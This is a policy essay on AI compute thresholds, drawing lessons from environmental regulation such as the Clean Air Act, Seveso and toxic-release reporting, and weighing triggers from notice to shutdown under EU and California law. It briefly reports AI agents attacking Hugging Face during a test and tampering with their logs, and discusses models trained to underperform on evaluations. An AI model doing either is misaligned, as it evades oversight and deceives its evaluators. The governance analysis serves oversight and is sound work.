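The central lesson carries over well, since models trained with the same compute can pose very different risks. Europe's AI Act allows for this by letting the Commission designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 uses two tests, compute and revenue, but both measure size. If a company trained a model on 5 × 10^25 FLOP specifically to break into computer networks, SB 53 would not cover it.

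The court's second objection was that a large project could escape assessment by being split up. Ireland's forestry rule already counted any neighboring land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, but several developers could still plant up to 70 hectares each, side by side, with no assessment of the whole.

This objection applies only partly to AI. Fifty one-hectare peat cuttings remove as much bog as one 50-hectare cutting, but if ten companies each train a model with 10^24 FLOP, none of those models will be as capable as one trained with 10^25. Adding up compute makes sense when all of it contributes to the same model, as when a developer spreads its work across three cloud companies. It also makes sense for inference, because copies of a model in different data centers can work on the same attack.

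The Commission lost one part of the case. It wanted Ireland to assess the growth of sheep grazing, which it said was badly degrading land in the west. The court agreed that sheep farming had grown without restraint, but the Commission hadn't shown that grazing was a "project" under the directive, so no threshold could have required Ireland to assess it. California had a similar problem with the Hugging Face attack, where the law's definition of an incident probably mattered more than its compute threshold.

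### When the number is in the statute

The US Clean Air Act shows how a sensible number can become absurd when it meets a new problem. The act requires an operating permit for any plant with the potential to emit 100 tons a year of a pollutant. That works for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, but burning fuel produces far more carbon dioxide. Natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat. A boiler that burns 195,000 Btu an hour therefore has the potential to emit

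117 × 0.195 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 100 tons

of carbon dioxide a year. A boiler of that size might heat a large house.

When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to regulate greenhouse gases, it recognized that the statutory thresholds would make its permit programs unmanageable. Its "Tailoring Rule" of 2010 effectively raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, the Supreme Court decided that the agency couldn't rewrite the numbers that Congress had enacted. According to Justia's summary of the case, *Util. Air Regulatory Grp. v. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2014), the Clean Air Act doesn't allow EPA to require a permit solely because of a plant's potential greenhouse gas emissions. EPA could still make plants limit those gases if they needed a permit for other pollutants.

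American AI laws could have the same problem. The California Department of Technology may well conclude that 10^26 operations is now too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, but only the legislature can change the number. The European Commission can adjust its own threshold, which avoids this problem, but officials under pressure from industry could raise the number as easily as lower it.

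The need to adjust is also greater for AI. EPA had a single mismatch to correct, and a threshold of 100,000 tons could have served for years. A compute threshold keeps going out of date as training methods improve, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as update its value. The Clean Air Act ran into trouble when a number chosen for one group of pollutants was applied to a very different one, and the 10^26 figure may have a similar problem. It dates from 2023, when developers used nearly all their training compute for pre-training, and the same total might mean something quite different for a model that did much of its learning through reinforcement learning.

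### Lower thresholds for worse hazards

EPA had more freedom with the Toxics Release Inventory, where it lowered the reporting thresholds for mercury, lead and other persistent chemicals. It could justify the lower thresholds with measurements of how long a chemical lasts and how strongly it accumulates in fish.

The closest equivalent in AI was the 2023 executive order's lower threshold for biological models. The order relied on the type of training data, which a developer knows before training starts. Regulators could define other hazardous classes the same way, such as models trained mostly on attacks against software. But this is a much weaker guide than EPA had, because no test on the data corresponds to measuring mercury in fish. Two biological models could learn from the same amount of DNA data, and only one of them might be useful for designing a virus.

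A low threshold also has to rely on honest reporting, because satellites can't detect a few dozen GPUs. That need not rule it out, since EPA asks companies to calculate from their own records how much mercury they handle, and can penalize them for failing to report. A state could similarly ask biology companies to calculate their training compute from their logs.

Regulators should read data collected under a reporting threshold carefully, because a small change in activity can look like a large one. *What do we really know* (Bennear, 2008) uses Massachusetts records to study how reporting thresholds affect the conclusions people draw from toxic-release data. Suppose a factory uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent one year and 9,900 the next, and 10% escapes each year. Its actual releases fall only from 1,010 pounds to 990, but its reported releases fall to zero because it is now below the 10,000-pound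 threshold for that kind of use. Similarly, if developers cut their training runs from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25, the runs would disappear from a register with a 10^26 threshold, though the models would be almost as capable.

### Staying just under

Some American hog farms appear to have limited their size to avoid regulation. In 2003, EPA tightened its rules on how large livestock farms handle manure. The size threshold for the hog farms studied stayed at 2,500 animals, so any change around that number was probably a response to the stricter rules. Sneeringer and Key (2012), in *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size*, compared farm sizes in the 2002 and 2007 agricultural censuses. In 2002 the number of farms varied smoothly across the threshold, but by 2007 there was a sharp break at 2,500. They estimate that 8% of the potentially regulated farms near the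 threshold avoided the rules by staying just below it, and up to 23% in some states.

Economists call this pattern "bunching", and it also appears in air pollution permits. Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, collected permit data for 46,348 facilities in nine states. In preliminary results, they find plants clustered just below the Clean Air Act's thresholds for major sources. In their model of the 100-ton threshold, building a major source is worthwhile only if the plant has the potential to emit about 124 tons or more. Owners who would otherwise build slightly smaller plants do better to stop at 100. Plants above the threshold get more inspections, penalties and other enforcement, by about half a standard deviation on the paper's combined index.

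The law intends some of this, since a plant that accepts a binding limit on its operating hours gives up the right to pollute more. But the overall result can still be disappointing. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) linked records of Iowa's hog farms to water monitors downstream. After the 2003 rules, ammonia fell by 6 to 8 percentage points downstream of the large farms, mostly in months with heavy rain, so it seems the rules did reduce spills and runoff. Pollution rose downstream of the mid-sized farms, which were exempt. The number of these farms also grew, because the rules encouraged people to enter the business below the threshold, according to Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025). The researchers couldn't distinguish the overall effect on water quality from zero.

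New businesses may respond to thresholds more than existing ones do. California makes companies pay for their greenhouse gas emissions if they emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* (Oumarou, 2024) compares emissions in 2011, before the program, with those in 2013. Firms clustered just below the threshold afterward, but the cluster disappears without the firms that entered after 2011. An existing factory is expensive to rebuild, while a company building a new one can choose equipment with the threshold in mind.

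An AI developer is in the position of the new factory every time it plans a training run. Staying under is also cheap. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 gives up a tenth of its compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, that tenth is worth only

ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.096 years,

or about five weeks of progress. A hog farmer who stops at 2,499 animals gives up the savings of a larger farm for as long as the farm stays that size.

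The duties under SB 53 are light, so developers may not think them worth avoiding. There is no sign that Anthropic kept its models below 10^26 operations to escape regulation, and it has asked for a lower threshold. But outsiders would struggle to tell if a developer did this. Sneeringer and Key could see farms bunching just below the regulatory threshold because the census counted farms of every size. A register that began at 10^26 would omit runs of 9 × 10^25. To find out whether developers are staying just under the threshold, regulators will need at least a short report from those somewhat below it.

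Bunching can also result from how quantities are reported. In Massachusetts, whoever is responsible for a hazardous waste spill must hire a licensed contractor to score its severity. Marion and West (2023), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, find many scores just below the thresholds for government oversight, which suggests that the contractors favor the clients who pay them. AI developers estimate their own training compute, and the European Commission allows them a 30% margin of error. A run that used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be reported as 9.1 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold. An honest developer is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate, so a regulator should be suspicious if estimates cluster between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25.

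### Watching only some of the time

Air pollution monitoring shows what can happen when people know the inspection schedule. To save money, the EPA lets many sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate daily pollution around these sites, including on days when the monitors were off.

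The air was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days, similar to the average difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% in counties that had recently come close to breaking the federal standard. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and where there was a gap, it disappeared when the site stopped monitoring. These checks make weather and chance unlikely explanations.

Local governments, which face penalties if a county fails, seem to have taken part. They were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. Some may also have turned monitors off when they expected bad air. *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, found that a monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, it found clusters with a similar pattern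 in 14 metropolitan areas.

A fixed inspection schedule would be even less suitable for GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days, so a whole training run could fit between two inspections six days apart. A developer could also save and pause a longer run, then use the chips to answer customers' questions during inspections.

Regulators of computing have one advantage over regulators of air pollution: cloud companies record every chip-hour they sell, and a regulator can read those records months later. There is no direct record of how dirty the air was on a given day unless someone measured it then. The advantage is smaller where a developer owns its cluster and keeps its own logs, as the counties did with their monitors. AI software can also tamper with the evidence, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did with their logs.

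In both studies, researchers found the problem by comparing official monitoring data with another source. A regulator could do the same with GPUs by checking a developer's logs against its electricity meter. By EPA's 1993 figures, daily monitoring of particle pollution cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. With about 600 sites on the cheaper schedule, EPA was saving around $12 million a year. Continuous metering at the few dozen largest AI data centers would probably cost very little compared with their chips.

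### What changes when companies publish their numbers

SB 53 and the similar state laws rely mainly on disclosure, so it matters whether disclosure changes what companies do. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has been a good test. Since 2010 it has required facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions, which EPA publishes.

Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, finds that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. The facilities seem to have compared themselves with their competitors, and worry about future laws gave them a reason to emit less. Measuring emissions without publishing them doesn't appear to have had this effect.

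The response from power plants was less encouraging. Yang, Muller and Liang find that plants covered by the program lowered their emission rates by 7%, but company-wide rates did not fall. Companies that owned plants on both sides of the threshold shifted emissions to plants that didn't have to report. Emission rates at those smaller plants rose by 25% to 56%, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary of an earlier version of the study.

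An AI law could avoid some of that by asking each company to report its total training compute as well as the figure for each large model. Officials would then notice if a developer moved most of its work into models just under the threshold.

It is less clear that publishing compute would make anyone safer. A power company can improve its published figure by burning less coal, which helps the climate, but a developer can report less compute by using more efficient methods to produce the same model. For disclosure to have the effect Tomar found, companies would need to publish something they ought to reduce, such as the number of times their agents gained access to systems without permission. California keeps its summaries of internal risk assessments confidential for good security reasons, but this means developers can't compare themselves with one another, and comparison seems to be why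 the greenhouse gas program worked.

The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program may not last. In September 2025, EPA proposed permanently ending it for 46 source categories, according to the agency's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). While working on that proposal, EPA postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports by seven months, to October 30, 2026. Researchers needed years of data to learn how companies had responded to the program, and the 2023 executive order on AI didn't last long enough for anyone to learn how companies responded to it.

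### Where the comparison holds

Environmental thresholds work because of several features of chemicals and pollution. GPUs share some of them.

| Feature | Chemicals and pollution | GPUs and training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can measure it before the harm | Yes, from stocks and plant designs | Yes for large clusters; for a training run, only from the developer's plan |
| Officials can add up different kinds | Yes, by how toxic they are | Yes, but only by how fast they are |
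| A unit is equally dangerous each year | Roughly | No |
| Spreading the hazard takes more of the substance | Usually | No, because copying a model takes almost no compute |
| Past accidents help to set the number | Yes, over decades | Hardly at all yet |

Environmental and GPU thresholds are most alike in that both rely on measurements made before harm occurs. The Clean Air Act's "potential to emit" works much like a capacity threshold for a cluster, because both describe what the equipment could do at full capacity, and both overstate what it does in practice. Ozaltun and colleagues found that, among the plants they studied near the major-source threshold, actual emissions were only about a fifth of potential emissions. Similarly, most large clusters may turn out to be doing something other than training a frontier model.

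The owner of a plant can lower its potential to emit by accepting an enforceable limit. A similar rule for AI might exempt a company with 50,000 H100s from a developer's duties if it agreed to use them only for inference and the regulator could verify that it did. Verifying this is harder than reading a factory's operating log, but power meters may eventually make it practical.

Europe's Seveso directive adds up the hazards that one operator holds at one site. Its method would also suit a developer that splits its training among several cloud companies, but a compute regulator would have to add up the developer's compute use everywhere.

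Seveso's combined weight for dioxins adjusts for each one's toxicity, while an H100-equivalent adjusts only for chip speed. Ten thousand H100-equivalents therefore count the same whether they are used to forecast the weather or to train a model to hack into banks.

Still, crossing a compute threshold can have similar consequences to crossing an environmental one. A factory that stores 12 tonnes of chlorine has to tell the authorities and show that it is taking precautions, even though it hasn't done anything wrong. When a compute threshold triggers the same duties, a poor match between compute and danger is tolerable, because the regulator looks more closely before deciding anything else. A ban needs a much better match, and few of the environmental thresholds described here would be accurate enough to support one.

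### Where it breaks down

The first serious difference is that the same amount of compute can train a more capable model as training methods improve. If chlorine became three times as dangerous per tonne every year, the 10-tonne threshold would have to fall to 3.3 tonnes after one year and 370 kilograms after three to cover the same danger. EPA made a one-time cut to its threshold for mercury compounds, from 25,000 pounds to 10, a factor of 2,500. If training methods improved threefold each year, a compute threshold would need a cut that large about every seven years, or more often than every three and a half years if they improved tenfold.

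The relationship between compute and risk changes over time, whereas a chemical's toxicity stays the same. The damage from a chemical leak does depend on the wind and who lives nearby, and environmental regulators do revise their estimates of toxicity, but they do so because they have new measurements of the same substance.

Danger is also less concentrated in the largest AI models than emissions are in the largest firms. In Oumarou's data on California, an average of four firms in ten were below the 25,000-tonne threshold, but they produced only 1.12% of emissions. The state could ignore these firms and still cover almost all of the harm, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. A regulator can't make that calculation for AI. Models below 10^26 FLOP might account for 1% of the danger, or for most of it if one of them is unusually good at designing viruses.

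Copying makes this worse. Doubling the chlorine at a site requires making and delivering more chlorine, which the authorities can count, but a thief can copy a trained model's parameters without using any training compute. A training threshold therefore gives the regulator one opportunity to act, which may be gone once a developer publishes the model or loses control of it. Laws on invasive species are a closer comparison than laws on chemicals. A few animals can multiply, so governments generally list the species they want to keep out instead of setting a tonnage. In the Irish bogs case, the court said that a project's size shouldn't decide whether anyone assesses it if its nature creates a risk of irreversible damage. Publishing a model's parameters is close to irreversible, so there is a case for testing a model before publication, even if it is well below the compute threshold.

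Finally, regulators have decades of accidents to consult when they set a threshold quantity for chlorine or ammonium nitrate. There is no comparable list of AI accidents sorted by training compute. The Hugging Face attack would be one entry, but OpenAI hasn't published the FLOP figure for its main model.

The Irish case is a good argument against waiting for a longer list. American law on new chemicals also works without one, though EPA's scientists can compare a new molecule with similar ones whose effects they know. Evaluators can likewise test an AI developer's previous model. The results will give them a fair idea of which existing skills will improve, but are a poor guide to skills that no earlier model had.

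## What should happen when a threshold is crossed, and is compute the right trigger?

A developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to tell a regulator about the model and let outsiders test it. Before officials delay the model or shut it down, they should have evidence of what it can do or has already done, because the threshold shows only that the developer used a lot of computing power. Most defenders of compute thresholds take roughly this view. The main exceptions are people who want to slow AI development as a whole and would use compute to limit research itself.

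### From a form to a shutdown

The table lists a regulator's main options, starting with the lightest.

| Response | What the developer must do | Evidence that should justify it | Is compute enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Say that it plans a large training run | Planned compute | Yes |
| Information | Describe the model, its security and its expected abilities | Planned compute | Yes |
| Outside testing | Give independent evaluators access | Compute, risky training data, or the abilities of the previous model | Usually |
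| Required safeguards | Add security, monitoring or limits on use | Test results or past incidents | Only for basic precautions |
| Delay | Hold back training, internal use or release | Tests that show a serious danger the safeguards don't control | No |
| Shutdown | Stop running the model | Harm that is happening or close, and a developer that can't or won't contain it | No |

The evidence has to get stronger because mistakes get more expensive. As a rough guide, a response is worthwhile if

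p × H > C.

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the harm the response would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the response. Suppose H is $10 billion. A notice that costs $10,000 to prepare is worthwhile if one model in a million is dangerous, and $1 million of testing is worthwhile if one in 10,000 is. A delay that costs $1 billion needs a probability of one in ten. (The example flatters the notice, which prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it.)

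Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If one of them were dangerous, the chance that any given model was the dangerous one would be about 0.6%. That is ample reason to test them all, but not nearly enough to justify delaying any of them.

Test results change the odds that a model is dangerous. Suppose the tests flag 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. They would probably flag the dangerous model and about eight harmless ones, so a flagged model would have about a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is borderline for a delay. If a second, independent set of tests with the same error rates also flagged it, the chance would rise to about 66%. Real tests would probably share some blind spots, so the second flag would raise the chance by less.

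The formula also shows why Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, don't want to wait for test results. They think the harm could be human extinction. If H is a million times larger, a $1 billion delay is worthwhile at one chance in ten million, and a large training run may be enough evidence. Much of the disagreement about what a threshold should trigger is about how large H is.

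Compute suits the lighter responses because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, developers can estimate it before training. Early information also helps governments with what Singer, Bateman and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon may lock in bad rules but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

But some safeguards are needed before test results are available. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a developer needs secure containment before testing starts. It also needs protection against theft before there is a model worth stealing. Compute is a reasonable trigger for both, because any developer training a very large model should have them anyway.

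Duties should also be able to end. In comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggest exempting a model from some requirements if months of use show that it hasn't added to a particular risk, or if people have stopped using it. That would reduce the burden of false alarms without raising the threshold.

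### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission already has most of the powers in the table. In its online text of the AI Act, Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and ask for access to the model or its source code. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that evaluations can take place before release.

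*Article 93* sets out the stronger measures. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. Officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which gives it a chance to fix the problem voluntarily.

Compute matters mainly at the start of this process, where the 10^25 threshold applies. Even there, *Article 90* lets the Commission's scientific panel raise an alert about a model below the threshold if it suspects a concrete risk.

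The European rules are less clear about what evidence the Commission needs for the heaviest measures. Article 93 ties demands for risk reduction to the results of an evaluation, but it requires only that a request for a restriction or recall be "necessary and appropriate". Restrictions, withdrawals and recalls also make most sense for models that customers can buy. The Commission would have to rely mainly on its power to demand risk reduction if a developer used a model only in-house.

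A staff shortage may limit the Commission more than the wording does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grows as Kumar and Manning forecast and the unit doesn't grow, each employee will have between four and five models to oversee by the end of 2028. The Commission will need a way to choose which models to test thoroughly, and compute alone won't be precise enough.

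### Anthropic's plans for blocking a model

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving governments legal authority to block dangerous AI deployments, with fines tied to a company's global revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill disappointed many people who had wanted governments to have this authority.

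The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

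Independent evaluators would check models and have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. They would have to register with the department, but a developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer argued that Anthropic's version made it harder to block a dangerous model and set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite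 it.

Involving a court has some merit, because blocking a model can cost its developer a lot of money, and a judge makes it harder for a government to punish a company it dislikes. But the requirement that harm be imminent doesn't suit some dangers. If a developer is about to publish the parameters of a model that can design viruses, the harm may be a year away and come from someone nobody has identified, yet the last chance to prevent it is before publication. A court petition is also slow compared with an attack by AI agents, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

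### California's shutdown power

The California review that followed the Hugging Face attack proposes letting state officials order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story, describes this power as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. Developers of large systems would have to show in advance that they can shut those systems down.

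California would also be stricter than Anthropic's draft about who does the testing. The state would license auditors and could revoke the license of any that lacked independence or expertise. The review suggests that officials might assign auditors, so that developers couldn't choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates models for several leading developers, told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

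Another recommendation would give the state the power to limit recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. A training threshold doesn't measure that compute. Two companies might train identical models with 10^26 FLOP each, and only one might then use thousands of copies to design the next model.

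Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators moved sooner, introducing AB 1 on December 7. The bill would add evaluators based inside the companies, a shutdown power and stronger enforcement to SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that it would also lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. The bill therefore uses compute to decide which developers outsiders should watch closely, and reserves the shutdown power for emergencies.

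Delay is the least developed of these powers. One proposed ballot initiative in California, summarized by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, would create a commission to review companies' notices of planned "capability expansions" and, in limited circumstances, delay them. A planned increase in what the AI can do would trigger the process, so the initiative would need some way to estimate that increase in advance.

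### Limiting the compute spent on research

A developer can stay under any limit on individual training runs and still make rapid progress by running thousands of small experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes capping the total share of a company's compute that goes into capability research, meaning work that makes AI models more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

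The plan has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip and the person or customer responsible. For a research job, the log also covers the code and data, and any AI agent that started it.
2. The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else. It also estimates how long chips were idle.
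3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the log and the published figures.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the cap cuts capability research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They call this a rough estimate and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

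For example, a company with a million H100-equivalents has 336 million H100-hours available every two weeks. A 15% cap would let it use about 50 million of them for capability research. If the log, including idle time, added up to only 300 million, the auditor would need to find out what happened to the other 36 million, which would be enough for a training run of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of the plan, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a developer that reported 15% might really be using 21%. The cap would still slow research considerably. But for a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is about 20 million H100-hours every two weeks, or 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A system that accurate could enforce a cap fairly well and still miss a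 whole training run above the European threshold.

The main weakness is the difficulty of separating capabilities work from safety work. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that they can't define this precisely. For example, training a model to notice its own mistakes makes it more trustworthy and better at writing software. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest that doubtful cases should count toward the cap. This makes cheating harder, but it also discourages some useful safety research.

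*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, the group Dean and Larsen work with, suggests a way around this problem. A company would have to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety research, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, and publish the results and most of the code. If it used that compute to make its models more capable instead, publication would let its competitors benefit too. But researchers might avoid experiments on the company's best models for fear of giving away secrets, and those may be the models that most need studying.

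A percentage cap also gets looser as a company buys more chips. With a million H100-equivalents, a 15% cap leaves 150,000 for research, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks at 40% utilization. The world's total AI computing speed recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a company grew at that rate, in about a year and a half 15% of its chips could do as much research as 66% could when the cap began. Dean and Larsen intend the cap to buy time for stronger measures, and by this calculation it probably couldn't do much more.

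Cutting capability research may also not be the best way to free compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking that compute only from customers with taking it from capability research as well. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking the compute only from customers lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. The 75% is an assumption, and the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it allows little of the extra time that Dean and Larsen want.

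IFP, a Washington think tank, would make such restrictions conditional. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them, then encourage companies to move resources elsewhere only if they crossed one. This avoids slowing useful work too early, but someone has to detect that a company has crossed the threshold before the research gets much further.

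Even critics of a cap may want the log. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any restriction on AI research needs such a log, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. For example, if a law barred a company from using its newest model for research, auditors could check the company's main cluster and find nothing wrong while the company used the model for research on another cluster.

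### Company size as a trigger

A law can also target companies instead of models. Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper. They suggest that a company's spending on AI research and development could determine whether the rules apply to it.

Research spending has advantages over revenue and training compute as a trigger. A spending threshold covers a startup with billions from investors and no sales, which California's revenue test puts in the lighter category. It also covers a company that trains ten models just under a compute threshold, or does most of its work in small experiments. Many of the things a regulator cares about, such as security and how staff handle warnings, are features of the company. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face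 attack, for example, involved much more than the properties of one model.

Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute, at least in combination with other measures. They argue that the special risks of advanced models come from the models themselves, while the companies that make them vary a lot. They also think a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and related to the risk, and that compute comes closest to meeting these criteria. Developers would find it hard to use less compute without ending up with a weaker model, and most can easily tell whether they are above or below a threshold, because models often differ in compute by a factor of ten or more.

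They made this case in April 2025, when they could say that bigger models were generally better. Their case is weaker now that Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models below 10^26 FLOP. Their point about specialized models still holds, and it is an even stronger objection to spending thresholds than to compute thresholds. A company can train a dangerous biological model for so little money that no plausible spending threshold would cover it.

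### Measured capabilities as a trigger

Capabilities are closer than compute to what regulators worry about. A law could impose extra duties for any model that can break into a well-defended network without help, however much compute was used to train it and whoever made it. Such a rule wouldn't go out of date as training methods improved.

But the evidence comes only after training, and companies could train a model to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested skill and seeing whether its scores jump. That takes time and close access, so a regulator couldn't do it for every model. Arnold and Bernardo therefore recommend using compute as an "initial filter" and capability tests for the models it selects.

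A trigger could go further and use estimates of the risk itself. AI Futures Project describes a system in which outside assessors with full access to a company estimate the chance that its work will lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a limit, such as 1% a month. A company could meet the limit by slowing down or by making its models safer, which a compute cap doesn't reward. But 1% a month is an enormous risk to permit, and assessors have no good way to tell 1% from 3%. AI Futures Project also warns that companies would press the assessors for low estimates and that a hostile government could use the system against a company it disliked. A compute limit is cruder but applies to every company in the same way.

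### Combining triggers

If a law applies only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a spending threshold, it misses every model that either test would miss. If exceeding one threshold is enough, the law raises every false alarm that either test would raise. Requiring only one therefore suits light duties, since a false alarm does little harm, while requiring both suits heavy duties, as long as one of the conditions is evidence of danger.

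California's SB 27, introduced on the same day as AB 1, shows the difficulty. Starting in April 2027, it would cap the share of compute that a company uses for frontier AI research, though the bill doesn't yet give the percentage. It would also make companies wait before using a new model for that research. The limits would apply to a developer that had both spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous 12 months and trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

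In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill, and they have advised one of its sponsors, but they fear that developers could avoid it by doing their research with models below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the waiting period for larger models were nine months, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year. A company could then match a nine-month-old model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP with a new one of about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which it could use immediately. They want to remove or revise the exemption for smaller models. They also note that the bill requires outside verification of companies' compute reports only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

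SB 27 uses a compute threshold to exempt models from a limit on research. Compute is poorly suited to this purpose because a company with billions of dollars at stake has a strong reason to build models just below the threshold.

### Four cases

The following invented cases show how the triggers differ in practice.

- **Efficient frontier lab.** It trains one of the world's most capable models with 6 × 10^25 FLOP on 50,000 H100s. It has $5 billion in revenue and spends $3 billion a year on AI research. Tests show that the model is very good at hacking.
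- **Startup.** It trains an ordinary model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 4,000 rented H100s. It has $20 million in revenue and spends $60 million on research. Tests find nothing worrying.
- **Cloud firm.** It has 200,000 H100s in one data center and $10 billion in revenue. It runs other companies' finished models for customers and trains none of its own.
- **Small biological model.** A company of 15 people trains it on virus DNA with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, using 64 H100s. It could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

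"Missed" means that the trigger fails to pick out a dangerous model.

| Trigger | Efficient frontier lab | Startup | Cloud firm | Small biological model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Missed | Not covered | Not covered | Missed |
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | False alarm | Not covered | Missed |
| Cluster above 10^20 operations per second (about 101,000 H100s) | Missed | Not covered | False alarm | Missed |
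| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Not covered | False alarm | Missed |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Missed |
| Dangerous ability in tests | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if anyone tests it |
| 10^25 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological data, followed by tests | Covered | Covered until it passes the tests | Not covered | Covered, if the company reports it |

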